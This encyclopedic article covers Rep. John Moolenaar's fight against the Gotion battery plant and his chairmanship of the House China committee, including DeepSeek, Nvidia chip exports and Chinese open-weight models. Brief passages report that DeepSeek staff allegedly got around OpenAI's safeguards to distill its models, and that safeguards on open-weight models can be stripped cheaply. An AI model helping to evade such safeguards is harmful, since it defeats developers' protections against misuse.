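The decisive setback for the project came on November 7, 2023, when voters in Green Charter Township, where Gotion planned to build, recalled all five remaining members of the board that had approved it. Moolenaar called on Gotion and the state to end the deal. He said in a statement that any "burdensome costs" to residents would be the fault of the old board, state leaders and Gotion (John Moolenaar's office, 2023).

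The new board withdrew the township's support, and Gotion sued in March 2024. Big Rapids Daily News reported that Moolenaar, at an event in the township hall, compared the dispute to "David and Goliath", with a town of 3,200 people facing a subsidized multinational. As late as June 2026, *The US town, the Chinese company and the bankrupting battle* (Razdan, 2026) warned that the township could pay a "staggering financial price" for its victory.

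By then the plant project was over. The state had declared Gotion in default in September 2025, after more than 120 days without eligible activity on the site. Gotion's lawyer, Mark Heusel, blamed the litigation and opposition that he said rested on "racist and ethnically charged stereotypes", according to Bridge Michigan. When the state demanded its land grant back, he refused. He proposed that the township buy the land for $23.7 million, or that the state take it over and forgive the debt, according to Michigan Public's *Chinese company says it won't pay back state grant* (2026).

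The final settlement was close to Heusel's second offer. On November 30, 2026, a state board voted 10 to 0 to let Gotion keep the roughly $24 million in exchange for giving the 270-acre site to the state land bank, according to WYBR's *MEDC approves final Gotion settlement, ends battery plant project*. Gotion won $1 in damages from the township, so the township avoided the bill Razdan had feared. Mencarini (2026) reported in *MEDC board agrees to settlement with Gotion over failed EV battery deal* that a development group that had worked on the project also agreed to return its unused grant money with about $2 million in interest.

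Moolenaar regretted that taxpayers would get no restitution but was pleased that the community had stopped the CCP "from getting a foothold in their small town". In expressing regret, he did not mention the land, which the state now has.

Moolenaar played a limited part in the outcome. He gave local opponents a national ally and a national security argument, but his tax bill never passed, and the recall and the new board's refusal to issue permits stopped construction. The county lost 2,350 promised jobs, though the project might not have created that many. According to Bridge Michigan, the largest projects in the same state incentive program had produced none of the more than 13,000 jobs promised by October 2025.

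### Gallagher leaves and Johnson chooses

Gallagher had already decided not to run again in 2024 when he surprised colleagues on March 22 by announcing that he would leave Congress on April 19. The announcement followed a Republican backlash over his vote against impeaching Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, according to WPR's *Gallagher delays exit from Congress to support foreign aid package*. His resignation letter cited discussions with his family.

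The timing of Gallagher's exit hurt his party because leaving later would keep his seat empty for the rest of the year and reduce the Republican majority to a single vote. Defense News reported that Wisconsin would have held a special election if he had left before April 9. In a statement quoted in Federal Times' *Granger, Gallagher leave committee posts as House GOP majority shrinks* (2024), Gallagher said he had worked out the timeline with House Republican leaders and looked forward to seeing Speaker Mike Johnson appoint a new chair.

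Johnson chose Moolenaar the following Monday, March 25. A release from Speaker Johnson's office (2024) gave his reasons as Moolenaar's leadership experience in the private and public sectors, his academic background, and the respect he had earned from both parties through his "principled service in Congress". These reasons would have suited almost any committee, and Johnson did not mention Gotion or any expertise on China.

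Johnson never explained why he preferred Moolenaar to the other Republicans on the committee, but reporters linked the choice to his record on China. Han, in *New chairman is named for US House select committee on China*, pointed to the NO GOTION Act, and Picon (2024), in *EV critic Moolenaar to chair House China committee*, introduced him as a vocal critic of electric vehicles and of China's role in American battery production. The bill probably did help, because it had made him visible on the committee's subject and Gallagher had cosponsored it.

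Accounts of the handover give several dates, which mark different events:

- April 19 was the departure date that Gallagher had announced. He stayed past it to vote on aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan and on the TikTok measure.
- April 20 was the Saturday of those votes. The Diplomat's *Leadership Shift in the House China Select Committee* gives it as the date of his resignation, which is wrong.
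- April 24 was the day he left. His letter in the Congressional Record (2024) makes the resignation effective at 5 p.m.
- April 26 was the day the House heard the formal announcement that Johnson had designated Moolenaar as chair.

Johnson's office had said in March that Moolenaar would take over once Gallagher left, so April 24 is the best estimate of when Moolenaar became chairman.

### Doubts about the committee and its new chairman

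The Diplomat doubted that the committee would be as productive under Moolenaar. Gallagher had also sat on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees and used the annual defense bill to turn proposals into law, particularly on arming Taiwan. Moolenaar had no seat on either committee, and his work on Appropriations did not include defense. This was a serious weakness because the China committee cannot advance bills itself, although an appropriator has some influence over members who want money for their own priorities.

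The article also predicted that Moolenaar, who had endorsed Donald Trump's campaign to return to the White House, was unlikely to challenge him publicly over China. Gallagher had been one of the few House Republicans who criticized Trump openly.

Lobbyists spoke more favorably of Moolenaar. Feehery called him "more of a workhorse than a show horse", a contrast with Gallagher, who had courted more media attention, and Keiser said he was "certainly no dove on China". Both remarks come from a Bloomberg Government article excerpted in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *ICYMI* (2024). They are weak evidence of how he would perform, because the committee chose the excerpts and lobbyists have little to gain from insulting a new chairman.

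It was also uncertain whether the committee would continue after 2024. Some Republican members were unsure about renewing it, according to The Diplomat, and other committees might see it as a rival on their subjects. Elizabeth Hoffman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Roll Call that the next Speaker from either party would probably keep it. In February 2025, Speaker Johnson announced that it would continue for another two-year Congress with Moolenaar as chairman (Speaker Johnson's office, *The Select Committee will continue under the leadership of Chairman John Moolenaar*, 2025).

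## Chair of the House China committee since April 2024

The Select Committee cannot pass bills, so Moolenaar has worked mainly through letters, reports and public pressure. AI became his main focus in 2025. His effort to keep advanced American chips out of China has since put him in conflict with Nvidia, the largest maker of those chips, and at times with the Trump administration. He will lose the chair in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House.

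### Early priorities and the 2025 renewal

When Moolenaar took over in April 2024, Roll Call named supply chains and biotechnology as the committee's next subjects. In *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel credit the committee with giving Congress a "jump start" on rules for American investment in China and on the BIOSECURE Act, which is aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies. Some of that work began under Gallagher, so Moolenaar can claim only part of the credit.

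When Speaker Johnson renewed the committee on February 4, 2025, Moolenaar called the CCP the most significant national and economic security threat of the time. Johnson's office listed 12 other Republican members, including Darin LaHood, Moolenaar's partner on the NO GOTION Act. By then Moolenaar had already begun the investigation that would shape his next two years.

### DeepSeek, from letter to report

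DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025 because it came close to the best American systems. That month, Moolenaar and the committee's ranking member, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Mike Waltz, the national security advisor. According to BusinessWorld's *Lawmakers urge Trump to consider new curbs on Nvidia chips*, they asked the administration to consider export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, alleging that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within existing US limits.

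The two men published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on April 16, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). It has four main findings:

- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US government classes as a Chinese military company. The evidence was code that researchers at Feroot Security had found in DeepSeek's web login page. The committee acknowledged that the extent of any transmission was unconfirmed.
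- DeepSeek alters or suppresses its answers on 85 percent of politically sensitive topics. The committee took this figure from outside reporting.
- DeepSeek "highly likely" copied American models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. OpenAI had told the committee in writing that DeepSeek employees got around its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models.
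- DeepSeek probably has at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis.

The evidence for censorship is the easiest to accept, because anyone can ask DeepSeek and an American chatbot the same questions. The case for copying depends heavily on OpenAI, a competitor that had a commercial interest in the charge but was also best placed to see what DeepSeek's accounts were doing.

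The chip estimate is weak evidence of smuggling. It consists of 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the H800, H100 and A100. Nvidia had made the H20 and H800 for China and could sell them there legally for a time, so two-thirds of the estimated stock could have been bought lawfully. The committee had stronger evidence from Singapore, where prosecutors had charged three people in a case about illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

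Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi sent Nvidia a demand for information with the report. They gave the company until April 30 to provide details of any sale of more than 499 AI chips to customers in 11 Asian countries since 2020, including who ultimately used them, PYMNTS reported. Nvidia replied to the demand the same day, saying it strictly followed the rules. No public response from DeepSeek to the report has surfaced.

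### What followed the report

The administration banned H20 sales that spring, as Moolenaar had asked, though it is unclear how much his January letter contributed. The ban was short-lived. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that it would apply to resume sales, and Moolenaar objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the H20 was far better than anything Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could produce (House Select Committee on China, 2025). Its main advantage was its memory, which matters for inference (running a model after training).

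In response to the demand, Nvidia handed over documents about its 2024 dealings with DeepSeek. The documents showed that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support, and Moolenaar used them in a letter to Lutnick on January 28, 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He also cited a Jamestown Foundation study of Chinese military procurement records as proof that DeepSeek's models had since reached the People's Liberation Army.

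Moolenaar wrote that nothing public had marked DeepSeek as a military contractor and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary customer. He did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly helping the Chinese military. This strengthened his argument, because he could present the case as a warning that an American seller cannot tell which Chinese customers will end up working for the military.

### Which chips, and why

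The warning concerned the H200, which is more powerful than the H20. In December 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Moolenaar (2025) told Lutnick that he had "serious concerns" about giving China potentially millions of chips that were generations ahead of its own, and asked him to provide, by January 15, the evidence behind the decision. The Commerce Department's rule for the H200 required certification that the chips would not be used for military purposes. In the January letter, excerpted by his office, Moolenaar called for rigorous enforcement even if it stopped all H200 exports to China.

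He does not oppose all chip sales to China. In a television interview that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party republished in November 2026, he said policy had to distinguish between types of chips. He put Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, which the administration bars Nvidia from selling to China, among the "crown jewels". For other chips, he wanted to know where they were going, give American companies first access, and prevent smuggling and remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power in another country without importing chips.

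Moolenaar's AI framework, described in the House Select Committee on China's *The US Must Win the AI Race*, would require developers to train the most advanced models in the United States to keep the weights under American jurisdiction. It would also require countries that benefit from American AI to refuse Chinese military bases and agreements.

Moolenaar wants Congress to write the chip controls into law. He argued in the interview that companies need certainty and that policy should survive a change of administration. The reversals on the H20 and H200 support his argument, since each took only an executive decision. In November and December 2026 he repeatedly asked for "bipartisan export control legislation" in the annual defense bill, without naming a particular bill. Congress had not passed such legislation when he made his latest appeal, on December 1.

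The Diplomat's 2024 prediction that Moolenaar was unlikely to challenge Trump publicly over China was only partly right. He has opposed two of the administration's most important decisions on chips, but he addressed his objections to Lutnick and presented them as a defense of Trump's own goals. In the December letter, for instance, he promised full commitment to the president's vision of American dominance in AI. By November 2026 he was harsher about the Commerce Department, asking why it had gone a year without updating its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies.

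### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia mainly argues that if Washington cuts Chinese developers off from its chips, they will have a reason to build for Huawei's instead, and Huawei could eventually sell both chips and software to the rest of the world. Developers write programs to suit the chips they use, and the more programs there are for Nvidia's chips, the more attractive those chips become to other developers. Nvidia told the committee that it had worked with DeepSeek partly to promote this "ecosystem flywheel".

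Nvidia also disputes the military danger. It said China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces, "with millions to spare", and that it would make no sense for them to depend on American technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be nonsensical* reports that the company also said its critics were unintentionally promoting foreign competitors.

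The disagreement depends largely on whether Chinese developers would stay with Nvidia if they could choose. Moolenaar's committee thinks Beijing will not let them. In a report on chip smuggling and distillation, which it announced in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), the committee argued that China wants to control every layer of AI technology. It added in the summary that China still cannot make advanced AI chips at the scale or quality it needs.

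If both claims are right, sales help China through its years of shortage but win little lasting loyalty, so Moolenaar has the better argument for the near future. Nvidia's warning is harder to dismiss in the long run, because a ban also gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei and fund its improvement.

### Chinese models inside American companies

The smuggling report came out on April 16, 2026, and the committee held a hearing on AI the same day. In his written testimony, Mahmood estimated that China's most advanced AI was about seven months behind America's, and he addressed Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, as ranking member. Krishnamoorthi had put his name to the January 2025 letter, the DeepSeek report and the first demand to Nvidia. There is less evidence of Khanna working with Moolenaar, whose partners in his two largest inquiries of 2026 were other Republican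 chairmen.

The first of these inquiries began on April 29, when he and Andrew Garbarino of New York, chair of the Homeland Security Committee, announced an investigation of Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. The two chairmen published their findings on November 20.

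They found that American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and because no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details from the three companies that the committees examined:

- Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
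- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the original.

In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. They also warned about hacking. An American developer had reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous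 for general release five months earlier. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars.

The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The DeepSeek report had already recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal procurement.

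The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but equipment on a cell tower can't be replaced that quickly. The committees also accepted that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, so the main privacy charge against DeepSeek's app does not apply to Airbnb's use of Qwen. The chairmen's worry about tracing is better founded, because Composer 2 shows that a Chinese model can end up inside a well-known American product without its users knowing.

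### The Nvidia inquiry

Moolenaar's other large inquiry of 2026 concerned Megaspeed, a company that he said had obtained more than $12 billion of advanced chips. Investigators were looking into whether it had smuggled Nvidia's chips to China. Moolenaar said a Chinese national, whom he described as an alleged spy, had set up Megaspeed. He also wanted to know whether this person had influenced Nvidia's position on export controls.

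The committees seem to have approached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the start of November, since the Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans later said he had had 27 days to prepare. House Republicans also wanted to question Lutnick, according to CBS News' *GOP lawmakers push Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to appear before Congress*.

Huang resigned during these negotiations. In a statement dated November 12, Moolenaar called the departure a "firing" and urged Nvidia to appoint leaders who would put national security first (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA*, 2026). Huang returned 11 days after resigning, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026).

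The day after Moolenaar's statement, *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted Brian Mast, chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying that Huang had agreed to come. On November 17, Moolenaar, Mast and Rick Crawford, chairman of the Intelligence Committee, confirmed that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, would give interviews voluntarily (House Select Committee on China, *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress*, 2026), so the chairmen did not need to subpoena them.

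Members of two committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. They gave different accounts of what he conceded:

- Gregory Meeks, the Foreign Affairs Committee's ranking member, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The New Indian Express' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) quoted his statement.
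- The committee's Republicans described a weaker concession. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), they said that Huang had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but would not say whether he stood by his 2025 claim that there was no evidence of diversion.
- Moolenaar said that Huang had dropped his "longstanding argument" that chip smuggling was fake news.

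Two days later Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. His statement settles the main point, whichever account of the closed session is most accurate, but it does not show that Nvidia knew of the smuggling or took part in it.

In a statement his office published after the interview, Moolenaar called Huang "very naive" about China. He said Huang had claimed to know nothing about China's Ministry of State Security or the laws that require Chinese citizens to comply with the CCP's demands. Moolenaar found this hard to believe, but he welcomed signs that Huang was softening his opposition to a law against chip smuggling.

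He was less generous on December 6, after the Senate hearing, saying in ABC News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'certainly didn't tell us the whole truth'* (2026) that Huang "certainly didn't tell us the whole truth" and that there were discrepancies between the two appearances. According to the transcript, Huang had told the House members "I don't know" or "I don't recall" 260 times. Trump stood by Huang throughout, so the inquiry again put Moolenaar at odds with the president.

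### Re-election and the committee's future

Moolenaar ran unopposed in the primary and won a seventh term on November 3, 2026, with 61 percent of the vote against the Democrat Benjamin Ambrose. It was a very bad year for Republicans, and his share fell about four points from 2024. Democrats won at least 258 of the House's 435 seats, their largest majority since the 1992 election, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

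Six days after the election, Moolenaar appealed for the Select Committee to continue. In a statement from his office, he stressed the committee's bipartisan record and said that competition over AI made the next two years critical. At a forum the next day, he acknowledged that the decision belonged to the majority party's leaders, who write the House rules for each new Congress. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation* (2026), he noted that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had supported the committee under Speakers McCarthy and Johnson.

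Democratic leaders had made no decision public by early December. Doshi and Wessel want them to keep the committee but change its name, rhetoric and priorities. They want it to pay more attention to rebuilding American industry, subsidized Chinese exports, human rights, alliances, and cooperation with China on problems such as AI and climate change. They concede that criticism of its overlap with other committees is fair, but argue that no other body made up entirely of members of Congress looks at China policy as a whole. They add that many Democratic foreign policy groups now favor keeping it, including some that opposed its creation.

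If the committee survives, a Democrat will almost certainly chair it. Moolenaar's best realistic role would be ranking member, which would let him question witnesses and publish his own findings but not set the agenda. Republican leaders have not said whether they would choose him. If Democrats let the committee lapse, his seat on Appropriations would probably be his most useful position, because he could still try to attach limits on Chinese technology to spending bills.
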